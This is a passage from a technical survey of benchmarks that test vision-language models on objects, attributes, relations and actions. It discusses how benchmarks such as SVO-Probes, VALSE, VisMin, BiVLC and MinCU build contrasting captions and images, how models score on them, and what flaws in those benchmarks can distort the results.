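These results are for models that are now several years old. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, ran a similar comparison that includes SigLIP 2. They took a phrase such as "brown horse" from a COCO caption and appended a second detail from the same caption. A language model then altered only that second detail, and the tested model had to score the true version higher than the altered one. SigLIP 2 did so in 89.2% of cases when an object was replaced with a similar one (CLIP 83.5%), 78.6% when an attribute was changed (CLIP 71.7%), 62.6% when the relation word was changed (CLIP 68.0%) and only 46.7% when two objects swapped roles (CLIP 69.4%).

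The newer model is therefore better at objects and attributes but worse at relations and roles. Some of the altered details may be true by accident, because a language model wrote them without access to the pictures. This affects both models equally.

Three open generative models from 2025 scored between 88% and 90% on *Auto-Comp*'s two-object colour swaps, far above CLIP's 2023 results on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps. The models may account for only part of this improvement, because the items differ and *Auto-Comp*'s generated pictures are much simpler than the COCO photographs in SugarCrepe.

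### Adding one wrong detail to a true caption

Kargi and colleagues also asked what happens when the choice is between a short true description and a longer one that is partly false. They call the longer text a half-truth. If a picture shows a brown horse near a barn, the short text is "brown horse", and the half-truth might add that the horse is inside the barn. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the short text *A* a higher similarity to the image *I* than the half-truth *A*⁻:

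accuracy = P(*s*(*I*, *A*) > *s*(*I*, *A*⁻))

Across 25,606 comparisons on 5,000 COCO images, CLIP scored the short true text above the version with a false detail added in only 40.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 52.9% when the added detail was another object, with or without an attribute, and 32.9% when it was a relation. The figures for SigLIP 2 were 54.6% overall and 45.2% for relations.

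| What is wrong in the added detail | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | CS-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated object | 72.6% | 87.9% | 92.2% |
| Similar object | 41.3% | 60.8% | 68.9% |
| Attribute of an object that is present | 27.1% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Relation word | 21.0% | 31.3% | 66.8% |
| Roles exchanged | 24.2% | 24.5% | 64.1% |

These figures don't isolate relations. A caption that wrongly says the horse is inside the barn also mentions the barn, which is in the picture. Likewise, a caption with a wrong attribute, such as "a blue car", still mentions the car. CLIP scored lowest on these additions, which suggests that mentioning an extra correct object raises a caption's similarity to the image more than the false claim lowers it.

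The equal-length comparison supports this reading. When both texts mentioned the barn, CLIP scored the one with the right relation word higher in 68.0% of cases, compared with 21.0% here. CLIP captures some information about the relation, but not enough to offset the higher score it gives to a fuller description. This is a problem for image search, where someone who adds a detail to a query usually wants to exclude pictures that lack it, even if similarity is arguably supposed to reward fuller descriptions.

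CS-CLIP, which Kargi and colleagues built to fix this, is a version of CLIP with extra training on COCO. A language model splits each caption into short phrases about objects and relations and makes a slightly altered copy of each, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". Let *v* be the image's vector, *u* the vector of the true phrase and *ũ* that of the altered copy, all scaled to length 1. For each image, training reduces the loss

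−log [ exp(*v* · *u* / τ) / (Σ exp(*v* · *u*ⱼ / τ) + exp(*v* · *ũ* / τ)) ]

The sum runs over the true phrases *u*ⱼ sampled for all images in the batch, including *u* itself, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. The loss falls when the image becomes more similar to its own phrase and less similar to the altered copy. A matching term compares each phrase with all the images, and the model is also still trained on whole captions as usual.

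CS-CLIP scored the true short text above the altered one in 69.3% of cases overall and 65.5% for relations. The same training without altered copies reached only 55.2% overall. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of the altered phrases, because the same procedure generated them for training and for the test. CS-CLIP averaged 82.2% on SugarCrepe, compared with 76.8% for CLIP. Both models scored 29.8% on Winoground. On ColorSwap, a test in which colours change places, CS-CLIP scored 59.0%, slightly below CLIP's 60.7%.

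### How far the wrong word is from the right one

The half-truth results also show that comparisons between error types depend on the choice of replacement words. Replacing a dog with a cat and replacing it with a car are both object errors, but a picture of a dog looks much more like a picture of a cat than a picture of a car. In the table above, CLIP scored 31 points higher on unrelated objects than on similar ones, and 14 points higher on similar objects than on attributes. A benchmark that used unrelated objects for its object errors would have reported a gap of more than 45 points between objects and attributes, most of it due to the choice of replacement objects.

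SugarCrepe asked ChatGPT for a scene "as different as possible from the original scene", but its examples included fairly close replacements, such as a woman for a man and red for blue. It did not keep the distance between the original and its replacement the same for objects, attributes and relations. CLIP's scores of 91% for replaced objects and 80% for replaced attributes therefore can't show by themselves that it understands objects better.

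In CREPE, Ma and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to limit how far a replacement word's meaning could be from the original's. A replacement had to be an antonym of the original word or share a category with it two levels up. Dogs are canines, cats are felines, and both groups are carnivores, so the rule allows "cat" as a replacement for "dog" but not "car". The limit was also meant to avoid replacements that leave the caption true. If a dog is white and furry but the scene graph records only "white", replacing "white" with "furry" gives a true caption, whereas replacing it with "black" or "pink" is much more likely to give a false one.

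A replacement word can also be too close in meaning to the original. Changing "couch" to "sofa" leaves a caption correct, and Kargi and colleagues told their language model to avoid such synonyms. Colours are harder to judge, because people may disagree about whether a jacket is white or cream. Relations and objects have no obvious common scale, so it is hard to say whether changing "on" to "under" is a bigger step than changing "dog" to "cat".

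A designer can partly address this by writing two wrong captions for each item, one with a close replacement and one with a distant one, and reporting the results separately. A designer can also use a text encoder that is not being tested to measure how similar the right and wrong captions are, then compare error types only among items with similar values. Swaps need the same care, even though they introduce no new words, because swapping the colours of a white shirt and a black one changes the described picture far more than swapping white and cream.

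## Testing actions and who does what to whom

A model can often guess the verb from the objects in a scene. If a picture shows a person, a horse and a saddle, "riding" is a good guess even without checking whether the person is on the horse. The other words in a caption can also be enough to guess the verb. Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, hid the verbs in COCO captions and had BERT, a language model that can't process images, fill them in. BERT's five best guesses included the right verb for 58.5% of the captions. A wrong verb is therefore a good test only if it suits the same people and objects as the right one, as "feeding" and "brushing" both suit a person and a horse.

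A single photograph also doesn't always show which action is happening, as with the half-open door. Actions with two participants usually require binding, because one is the agent, who acts, and the other is the patient, who is acted on.

### SVO-Probes: the same sentence with a different picture

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, which describes each picture by a subject, a verb and an object. A sentence about a girl lying on grass belongs to the triplet (girl, lie, grass). Its verb negative is a photograph of (girl, sit, grass). Both photographs contain a girl and grass, so recognising the nouns doesn't help a model tell the two photographs apart. A subject negative would be (puppy, lie, grass), and an object negative would be (girl, lie, beach). The sentence stays the same, so a model can't do well just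 by spotting odd sentences.

The triplets come from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million image-text pairs from the web that was common training data at the time. Hendricks and Nematzadeh wanted to test what models had learned from familiar material, so each triplet had to occur there at least five times. It also needed a partner that differed only in the verb. This left 11,230 triplets with 421 verbs. An image search supplied five pictures per triplet, and paid workers checked the material in three rounds:

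1. Three workers judged whether the subject, verb and object were all visible in a picture. A picture passed if at least two agreed that they were and it was not a cartoon. 58% passed.
2. A worker wrote a short sentence about the picture using all three words, or declined if the words didn't fit together. 86% passed.
3. Three workers compared the sentence with the positive and negative pictures and decided whether it matched one, both or neither. 68% of the image-sentence pairs passed, again by a two-thirds majority.

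Almost a third of the pairs failed the last round, although the pictures had already passed a check against their own triplets. One likely reason is that several verbs can fit the same picture. Someone jogging along a beach is also running, so a search for (person, run, beach) can return a picture that also fits "jog".

The benchmark has over 48,000 image-sentence pairs. As in FOIL, the models classified each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Hendricks and Nematzadeh gave matching and mismatched pairs equal weight in the average, so a model that always answers "match" scores 50%. The table shows the results for their base model, a joint model similar to ViLBERT.

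| What differs in the wrong picture | Accuracy on matching pairs | Accuracy on mismatched pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4% | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| Verb | 93.8% | 27.8% | 60.8% |
| Object | 94.4% | 52.4% | 73.4% |

Verbs were hardest, then subjects, then objects, for all seven versions of the model. The differences come almost entirely from the mismatched pairs. The base model accepted about 94% of the true sentences in every category, but also 72% of the sentences with a wrong verb.

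The order did not depend on how often the triplets appeared in the training data. Similarity of meaning explains only part of the order. Hendricks and Nematzadeh used word vectors learned from text to measure how similar each original word was to its replacement. The average similarity was 0.49 for subjects, 0.29 for verbs and 0.27 for objects. Closer replacements may have made subjects harder than objects, but verbs were about as far from their replacements as objects were. Sitting and lying may look more alike than grass and sand, and a measure based on text would not capture that visual similarity.

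Training the same model on COCO, whose captions people wrote for the pictures, doubled the share of wrong verbs it rejected, to 55.5%. It also accepted fewer true sentences overall (75.2%, down from 93.8%). Captions from the web often fit their pictures only loosely, which may teach a model to accept loose matches. Verbs were still the hardest type.

"Cut", "break" and "argue" were among the hardest verbs for all the models, and "skate" and "surround" were among the easiest. Skating usually happens in recognisable surroundings, while cutting may be visible only in the position of a knife. This can't be the whole explanation, because "participate" was also among the easiest. Surprisingly, the base model did worse on verbs that annotators in an earlier project had marked as reliably recognisable than on the others.

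### Hiding the verb

Beňová and colleagues argued that matching tests underestimate how well models understand verbs. These models judge a match from a summary of the entire picture and sentence, and they learned to do so mostly from randomly mismatched sentences that had little in common with the picture. A model can also answer correctly for the wrong reason. The joint model LXMERT rejected "The person ran on the trail" for a picture of a person walking, but the researchers found that the words that most influenced its decision were "person" and "trail", which both matched the picture.

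Their alternative, guided masking, uses only true captions. It hides the verb, and the model predicts it from the picture and the remaining words. When "walking" was hidden in "A person walking on a trail", it was LXMERT's top prediction, with a probability of 66%. An answer counts as correct if the verb, in any grammatical form, is among the model's top five predictions. The table gives the results of four joint models, including LXMERT and ViLBERT, on the true captions in SVO-Probes.

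| What the model receives | Right verb among five guesses |
|---|---|
| Caption and picture | 73.9–74.6% |
| Caption and picture with the subject hidden | 71.5–72.2% |
| Caption with the whole picture hidden | 59.6–62.9% |
| Caption only, BERT | 36.1% |

Beňová and colleagues concluded that the models understand verbs better than earlier work had suggested. The picture helped, but only by 11 to 15 points. The models found the right verb about 60% of the time without it, probably because they had learned from their training captions which verbs go with which nouns.

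Allowing five guesses also makes the test lenient. "Sitting" and "lying" could both be among the five most likely verbs for a girl on grass, so a model could pass and still accept either verb in SVO-Probes. Because the researchers didn't hide subjects or objects, their results don't show whether verbs are harder than nouns.

They also reran the original matching test and reported 46.3% for ViLBERT, which they described as below random guessing. However, this figure pools 11,571 matching pairs with 22,322 mismatched ones, and a model that always answered "match" would score only 34%. Giving both groups equal weight, as Hendricks and Nematzadeh did, yields

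(95.4 + 20.9) / 2 ≈ 58%

which is close to the 60.8% in the original study. Guided masking therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding. A model can get some information about the verb from a picture and still fail to reject a wrong verb. A more direct comparison would offer the model only "lies" and "sits", with and without the picture, and measure how much the picture shifts its choice towards the right one.

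### Replacing the verb or exchanging the participants

SVO-Probes changes who takes part in an action but doesn't swap the roles of two participants who are both present. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) tested verbs and roles separately. Annotators had already recorded the action in each picture and who or what filled each role, and a program turned these records into short captions such as "A man shouts at a woman."

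| Test | Example of a wrong caption | Items | CLIP | ViLBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action replacement | A man smiles at a woman. | 648 | 75.6% | 70.7% |
| Actant swap | A woman shouts at a man. | 949 | 68.6% | 68.3% |

Random guessing gives 50% on both tests. For the replacements, the researchers used BERT to generate verbs that fit the rest of the sentence, and excluded synonyms and words with a broader or narrower meaning. People then checked every item and accepted 83% of the replacements and 91% of the swaps, which suggests that finding a clearly wrong verb is harder than exchanging two roles.

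Verb replacements and role swaps both test actions, but they measure different abilities. A model that detects an open mouth and a tense face, but not whose they are, can reject "smiles" but can't identify whether the man or the woman is shouting. Another model might detect that the man is leaning forward and the woman is turning away. It could then identify him as the agent without distinguishing shouting from singing, so it would solve the swap but fail a replacement that used "sings to".

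The swap tests roles only if either participant could plausibly perform the action. Many of VALSE's swaps don't meet this condition, such as "A ball throws a tennis player". The text-only model GPT-2 scored 76.9% on the swap test, higher than all five image-text models. CLIP may have rejected some swaps because they were absurd, so its 7-point gap between the two tests may understate its difficulty with roles.

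An average over all of VALSE can be misleading about actions too. Additional training on 12 tasks raised ViLBERT's average from 63.7% to 75.1%, but its action scores fell to 65.9% for replacements and 58.9% for swaps.

### Pairs of frames and short clips

The wrong picture in SVO-Probes usually shows a different person in a different place. EqBen's video-based items avoid much of this variation by using two frames from the same video, each with its own caption, so the person, clothes and room can stay the same while the action changes. The model has to match both frames with their captions, as in Winoground.

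Each frame is still a photograph, so the format can test the difference between holding a cup and drinking from it, but in many cases it can't test the difference between opening a door and closing it.

A benchmark can instead show the whole event. *VELOCITI* (Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses ten-second film clips. Annotators had recorded who does what to whom in each two-second segment. In one clip, a man in a black hat smiles at a woman in a purple shirt, who later claps while a man in grey trousers spins on one leg. A language model turned the annotations into captions, and people checked every item.

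VELOCITI creates action errors in two ways. In the Action Adversarial Test, the language model generates a plausible action that doesn't occur in the clip. In the Action Binding Test, the new action comes from another moment in the same clip, where a different person performs it. For example, "The man in the black hat spins on one leg" would be wrong if someone else in the clip does the spinning. To reject it, the model being tested has to identify who spins as well as detect the action. VELOCITI creates agent errors in the same two ways, taking the wrong person either from outside the clip or from within it.

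The table shows results on 150 items per test. A model solves an item only if it answers "yes" to the true caption and "no" to the false one, so random guessing would solve 25% of items.

| | Agent from outside the clip | Agent from the same clip | Action from outside the clip | Action from the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 64.0% | 46.7% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.7% | 44.7% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
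| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.1% | 49.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| People | 91.5% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 91.5% |

Saravanan and colleagues concluded that errors made from the clip's own content are harder to detect. Their results support this for agents, where all three models scored at least 10 points lower on such errors, but not for actions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same on both action tests, and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 15 points higher when the action came from the same clip.

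The way the wrong verbs were chosen may explain this. The language model generated a plausible alternative, which could be close to the true action, while another moment in the clip may show something completely different.

The order found in SVO-Probes did not hold for every generative model either. On the full set of items, LLaVA-OneVision averaged 49.2% on VELOCITI's three agent tests and 35.8% on its three action tests. On the smaller set, GPT-4o scored 46.7% on agents and 50.3% on actions. One difficult agent test requires the model to recognise the same person across two events, so this comparison is less direct than the one in SVO-Probes.

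A question about a video clip may be answerable without seeing motion. When Saravanan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision a single random frame, its average score fell from 32.1% to 19.0%. They took this as evidence that the benchmark requires several frames. But each caption describes only a small part of the ten-second clip, so a random frame may miss the event. To find out whether motion matters, testers would need to show the model a frame from the moment the caption describes.

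### Matching actions to people in 2026

The models tested on VELOCITI date from 2024. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent results on a benchmark of 6,701 multiple-choice questions about short film clips. The answers come from annotations that record each person's actions second by second. In a first trial, people answered 53% of the questions correctly, and it took 14 rounds of revision to raise this above 90%.

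In one part of the benchmark, each image shows two people, one in a red box and the other in a blue box, and the question is "What is the person in the blue box doing?" One of the wrong options is always what the person in the red box is doing. In another part, the question is how the two people are interacting, and the wrong options swap their roles or their other visible actions. The table shows scores on the 1,194 questions that people also answered. Guessing gives about 25%.

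| What the question asks | People | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one of two people is doing | 92.4% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 54.4% |
| Which two things a person is doing at once | 94.0% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 52.4% |
| How two people are interacting | 92.8% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 27.6% |
| How a person's action changes | 84.5% | 68.8% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| Which of two people is watching someone | 89.6% | 47.2% | 39.6% | 33.2% |
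| All questions | 91.0% | 67.6% | 65.9% | 44.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are the only closed models in the comparison. Both date from 2025, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 match actions to people. *ActionLens* also has no corresponding questions about objects, so it can't show whether verbs are still harder than nouns.

The errors point to a problem with binding. If a model's mistakes on the two-person questions were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them would name the other person's action. The share was higher for 13 of the 16 models in this analysis. These models often recognised an action in the clip but attributed it to the wrong person.

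Some of these errors may arise because the model doesn't know which person the question is about. Faure and colleagues tested this with five models by replacing the coloured boxes with other ways of identifying the person. InternVL3.5-8B scored 58.7% with boxes, 52.7% with descriptions such as "second person from the left", and 39.5% with numerical coordinates for the person's position. On the two-person questions, all five models scored highest with boxes and lowest with coordinates. On the questions about interactions, the order varied, and Qwen3.5-27B did best with coordinates. A designer testing roles should therefore try more than one way of identifying the participants.

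More frames helped InternVL3.5-8B on questions about a change of action, where it scored 40.2% with one frame and 63.4% with eight. They made no meaningful difference to identifying a person's two simultaneous actions, which it did in 71.4% of cases from a single frame. Only the questions about change test the order of events, and they do not test vision alone. Models can guess some familiar sequences of actions, and one model did slightly better on these questions without the video.

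## Finding or making the contrasting images

A photograph of a girl in black facing a man in white would match the wrong caption in the running example. With such an image added, a model can no longer do well by rejecting whichever caption sounds odd, and the tester can also have it choose between images.

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024), in *BiVLC*, measured the effect by adding a second image, generated from the wrong caption, to SugarCrepe items. Each new group contains the original COCO photograph, the generated image and both captions. Open CapPa, a model trained to write captions, picks the right caption for 90.6% of SugarCrepe's photographs. If it were equally accurate on the generated images and its errors on the two images were independent, it would get both images right in about 82% of the groups. It got both right in 57.7%, and in only 14.7% when the wrong caption contained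 an added detail, where guessing gives 25%. Miranda and colleagues attribute this to the model's preference for certain wordings.

Most of the models were also worse at choosing between images than between captions. CLIP picked the right caption for both images in 75.8% of groups, but the right image for both captions in 52.4%. People scored 90.4% and 93.0%.

If only one caption mentions a certain object, a model can match both images to their captions by looking for that object, so adding a second image is not enough to make an item test binding. Every other difference between the images matters too.

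### Searching for photographs

Thrush and colleagues gave the work of building Winoground to four experts in computational linguistics and in research on images and language. The four could search the collection of Getty Images, a commercial picture agency, and they wrote the captions and looked for the photographs together. Each group had to meet two conditions:

- The annotator preferred each caption with its own image over the crossed pairing.
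- The captions contained the same words, or the same parts of words, in a different order.

In one group, the first picture shows a tree inside a shopping cart, and the second shows a cart up in a tree.

The method produced 400 groups with 800 different images. That is enough for a margin of error of about 5 points on an overall score, but not for close comparisons between narrow error types. A later re-annotation confirmed that some groups also require more than composition. For example, 24 groups require a non-literal reading of the images, such as matching a zebra to "it starts with Z and ends with A".

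The photographs usually differ in many ways besides the one the captions describe. Only 31 groups use two pictures from the same photo series, which typically show the same people against a similar background. Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *VisMin* that the extra differences make such benchmarks easier and make it hard to tell which aspect of an image a model has misunderstood.

Extra differences can also make a group harder. If the tree and the cart are much easier to see in one photograph, a model may give that photograph the higher score for both captions and fail the group, even if it has some ability to tell which object is inside the other.

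### Editing one image to make the other

VisMin's pairs come from changing a single aspect of one image. For objects and attributes, Awal and colleagues began with COCO photographs and proceeded in three steps:

1. A language model, Mixtral, read a caption such as "A dog in the middle of the couch", proposed an edit ("change dog to doll") and wrote the new caption. It made five proposals per caption, and a second pass with the same model discarded 40% of them.
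2. An object detector found the dog and masked the region it occupied.
3. An image generator repainted the masked region from the words "a doll" and left the rest of the photograph alone.

The researchers needed another method for counts and spatial relations because ordinary image generators could not change them precisely. The language model described a scene, such as a plate of cookies with a cup of coffee to its right, and gave coordinates for each object. A generator that accepts coordinates drew the scene. To change the relation, a program swapped the coordinates, cut the cookies and the cup out of the picture, and used another generator to blend them into their new places. To change a count, a program erased one or more objects, so the edited picture always has fewer objects than the original.

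A language model then wrote questions about what each edited image should show, and LLaVA, a generative model, answered them from the image. This automatic check removed 75% of the edited images. Five crowd workers then judged each remaining item in four steps, and at least four workers had to agree at every step. The table shows how often items met each criterion, with the first three rows covering the first step.

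| Criterion | Object | Attribute | Count | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image looks natural | 64% | 80% | 41% | 22% |
| The caption makes sense | 84% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
| The caption fits the image | 83% | 89% | 52% | 65% |
| The image shows the edit and no other change | 81% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| The instruction changes only one aspect | 81% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| The new caption makes that change and no other | 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

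Overall, 26% of the images passed the first step, and 80%, 84% and 95% passed the next three. If each rate applies to the images that passed the previous step, people accepted about one in six. With the automatic check included, about 4 of every 100 edited images reached the benchmark. The benchmark has 2,084 items: 579 for objects, 294 for attributes, 589 for counts and 622 for relations. Attributes are scarce because the language model found few to change in COCO captions, and most of its suggestions concerned colour.

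The two methods make it harder to compare error types. Object and attribute items contain a real photograph, while count and relation items are generated scenes, which often looked unnatural before people filtered them. A low relation score could therefore be partly due to unfamiliar pictures. The table below shows how often a model or person matched both images and both captions correctly.

| | Object | Attribute | Count | Spatial relation |
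|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 78.1% | 57.8% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 87.1% | 68.4% | 46.8% |
| People | 83.1% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 76.2% |

GPT-4o (2024) scored 47 points lower on relations than on objects, while people scored only 7 points lower. The relation pictures are clear enough for people, so image quality probably explains only part of GPT-4o's gap.

A simpler explanation for CLIP's result than confusion about left and right is that the two pictures have almost the same vector. The same caption then scores higher for both, and the model fails the group. Random guessing would do better because it would sometimes choose different captions for the two pictures.

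Image editors have improved since then. Mu and colleagues released MinCU in September 2026. It uses Google's Nano Banana 2, which edits a photograph according to a written instruction. A GPT model first selected clear, good-quality photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote four instructions for each photograph, to change an object, an attribute, a count and a position.

This gave about 13,800 edited images. A GPT model removed roughly 12.5% because the editor had ignored the instruction or changed something else. Two annotators then independently rated each remaining pair on a four-point scale. Mu and colleagues kept only the pairs that both annotators gave the top rating, which removed about another 15%. From the roughly 10,000 left, they chose the best 2,000 for the benchmark, 500 in each category, and set aside the rest for training.

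About three quarters of the edited images were therefore kept, compared with a few percent for VisMin. Much of this difference probably comes from the better editor, but the selection of source photographs and the different checks also contribute. Neither benchmark includes action edits, and video frames like EqBen's remain a useful source of images that differ in action.

### Generating both images

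Benchmark makers can also generate both images from the captions, as *Auto-Comp* does. This allows combinations that are hard to find in photographs, but image generators make some of the same binding errors that the benchmark tests for.

*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) made use of image generators' errors. Its 1,000 groups follow Winoground's rule that both captions use the same words, but only colour words change places. The captions came from people, templates and language models, and the pictures from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 3. For each caption, annotators chose the best picture or rejected the whole set. The choices included pictures made from the opposite caption, because a generator asked for a purple vase and green grapes may draw a green vase and purple grapes, which matches the other caption.

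Annotators also rewrote the template-generated captions while looking at both pictures, and could add details the pictures shared. This made the captions more natural without adding clues about which picture each one matched.

Generating the two images separately changes more than the caption edit requires. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, give the example of a child lounging with a remote in his hand. Changing "remote" to "toy" may also change the child's face, posture and clothes, as well as the background. To limit this, they used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the first image's attention pattern when generating the second. This pattern records how strongly each word affects each part of the image.

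The right amount of sharing depends on the edit. Too little lets the background drift, while too much can prevent the new object from appearing. Le and colleagues therefore made 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, with different amounts of sharing. CLIP removed pictures that fitted their captions poorly and selected the best remaining pair. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be CLIP's vectors for the captions, and *i*₁ and *i*₂ its vectors for the corresponding pictures. The selection score was

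(*t*₂ − *t*₁) · (*i*₂ − *i*₁) / (|*t*₂ − *t*₁| |*i*₂ − *i*₁|)

The score is high when the change from the first picture to the second points in the same direction as the change from the first caption to the second. This makes the collection unsuitable for testing CLIP, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying out the top of the fraction shows why:

*t*₁ · *i*₁ + *t*₂ · *i*₂ − *t*₁ · *i*₂ − *t*₂ · *i*₁

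If all the vectors have length 1, this is CLIP's total similarity for the correct pairing minus its total for the crossed pairing, so the procedure favours pictures that CLIP already matches correctly.

COCO-Counterfactuals contains 17,410 pairs of generated pictures, each made by replacing a noun in a caption, and many are flawed. Annotators chose the intended caption for 79.1% of the pictures made from original captions and 67.3% of those made from altered captions. Le and colleagues suggest that sharing attention with the first picture while generating the second sometimes kept the new detail out. The pairs may still be useful for training, but a test built from them needs human filtering.

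### Telling a generated image from a photograph

Generated images may contain patterns that models detect but people overlook. These patterns may affect a test, depending on which images its makers group together.

| Benchmark | First image | Second image | Pairs of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | Photograph | Different photograph | 400 |
| BiVLC | Photograph | Generated from the wrong caption | 2,933 |
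| VisMin, objects and attributes | Photograph | Same photograph with one region repainted | 873 |
| VisMin, counts and relations | Generated | Same image with objects moved or erased | 1,211 |
| MinCU | Photograph | Same photograph after editing | 2,000 |
| ColorSwap | Generated | Generated separately | 1,000 |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | Generated | Generated with shared attention | 17,410 |

The risk is clearest in BiVLC, because every group contains one photograph and one generated image. Miranda and colleagues trained two classifiers on top of CLIP models to tell them apart, and both classified every image in the benchmark correctly. The researchers then tried to solve the benchmark without comparing the content of images and captions, by matching photographs with captions that seemed to be written by people and generated images with captions that seemed to come from a language model.

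This trick found the right caption for both images in 67% to 75% of groups, close to CLIP's 75.8%. It found the right image for both captions in only 20% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The results differ because choosing a caption only requires judging which of the two seems more artificial. Choosing an image for a single caption requires deciding whether that caption is artificial, and the classifiers got this right only 57% to 61% of the time.

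Miranda and colleagues conclude that the models they tested do much more than detect generated material. This is reasonable for models that score each caption separately, but less certain for a generative model that sees both captions and both images in one prompt. Such a model could compare the captions directly and use signs of generation to match captions to images and images to captions.

Models can also be biased toward generated images, as *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reported for image search. Similarly, on BiVLC, CLIP chose the generated image for its caption in 82.8% of cases, but the photograph for its caption in only 69.2%. This bias lowers the score for choosing images, since a model that always picks the generated image gets one of the two captions wrong. Part of CLIP's difficulty with choosing images may therefore come from how the images were made.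 Another possible reason is that a generated image shows mainly what its caption mentions, while a photograph shows many other things.

ColorSwap avoids the mixture because all its images are generated, but models might not be able to interpret such images. Burapacheep and colleagues tested this by replacing the colour-swapped partner in each group with a random image and its caption. CLIP then matched 99.7% of groups completely, compared with 11.7% when the colours were swapped, so it can evidently recognise the contents of generated images. The random partners usually show different objects, however, so the check doesn't prove that CLIP recognises colours in generated images as well as it does in photographs. BLIP's matching head solved 87.3% of the original groups, which at least shows that the images contain the necessary information.

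### Traces of the edit

An edited photograph may also show where someone changed it. A repainted region can differ slightly from its surroundings in sharpness or lighting. Moving an object leaves two such regions, because the editor has to fill in the background at the old position and fit the object into the new one. This may be one reason so few of VisMin's relation images looked natural.

Traces of editing matter most in MinCU, because the model has to mark the place that changed. The original image also comes first in every pair. Mu and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3-VL on more than 8,000 pairs made the same way, and it scored 82.9 out of 100 on the benchmark. When they reversed the order of the images in half of the test pairs, the score fell to 73.9.

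Some of this drop may come from the scoring, since the reference descriptions were not reversed, and "a cup has disappeared" is wrong once the images are swapped. But a measure based only on the marked regions also fell, from 72.5 to 67.6. The model had therefore learned to rely somewhat on the order of the images, although it could still locate most changes.

The trained model scored only 32.5 on 501 pairs of natural photographs, which is further reason for caution. The photographs were not generally harder than MinCU, since the model scored 18.4 on them and 13.3 on MinCU before this training. Training raised the score on photographs from 19.1 to 47.9 for relations, but did not help with objects (14.4 before and 12.9 after) or attributes (22.5 and 22.0).

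A model that learned to find traces of editing would produce this kind of result, but so would one that learned the style of MinCU's descriptions, and real photographs can also differ in viewpoint and light. A benchmark maker could make editing traces less useful as a clue by passing the original image through the same editor, with an instruction that doesn't change how well either caption fits, so that both images contain traces. Randomising the order of the images is easy and removes the clue that the edited one always comes second.

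### Very small changes

Edits small enough to leave the rest of the image intact may be hard to see. Li and Peng (2026) deliberately used changes that cover less than 5% of a high-resolution image in *DiCoBench*. GPT-5.1 wrote several possible edits for each selected object, and the image generator FLUX.2 Klein carried them out. People then checked that each edit matched its description, looked natural and could be told apart from the other options.

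The model receives both images and chooses among four possible differences and "no visible difference", so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The table shows the results for each of the four kinds of difference. The last kind is a trace of some event, such as a footprint on a beach.

| What differs | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 97.6% | 49.4% | 35.3% | 28.3% |
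| Entity (an object replaced, removed or added) | 98.9% | 89.5% | 54.7% | 42.1% |
| Spatial relation | 98.0% | 82.0% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Trace of an event | 97.3% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 26.7% |

Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 85 attribute questions and 95 entity questions. With that many questions, Gemini 3 Pro's 40-point gap between the two types is far too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

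Fine visual detail explains much of the difficulty. Li and Peng cropped the images in a tenth of the benchmark around the relevant details, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose, then rose further when they enlarged the crops to the original image size. In a separate error analysis, they found that Gemini 3 Pro most often failed by overlooking the relevant detail. People also needed time to find these details, and their lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank when they had to answer quickly.

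The 5% limit applies to both attributes and entities, so the size of the edited region alone can't explain the gap between them. Attribute changes can be harder to see even when the objects are equally large, because replacing an object usually changes its outline, while flipping a tiny switch from on to off may alter only a few pixels.

The attribute questions also require little composition. The model has to find one changed object and recognise its new colour, material or state, but it doesn't have to match several objects to their properties. Gemini 3 Pro's 49.4% is therefore weak evidence about binding. Swapping the colours of a red switch and a green one would be a better test. Testers could run it with the switches at normal size and then enlarged, and a model that still failed on the enlarged images would probably have a problem with binding.

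## Having people check the items

Every method of making wrong captions and images produces some faulty items, as the high rejection rates for SVO-Probes and VisMin showed. If nobody finds the faulty items, they count against the models.

Five things need checking. The table suggests what to show annotators and what to ask them.

| What should be true | What the annotator sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
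| The wrong caption is false | The image and that caption alone | Is this caption true of the image? (yes, no, can't tell) |
| Only one thing changed | Both captions, and both images if there are two | What differences do you see? List them all. |
| The error type is right | Both captions, with the changed words marked | Does the change concern an object, an attribute, a relation or an action? |
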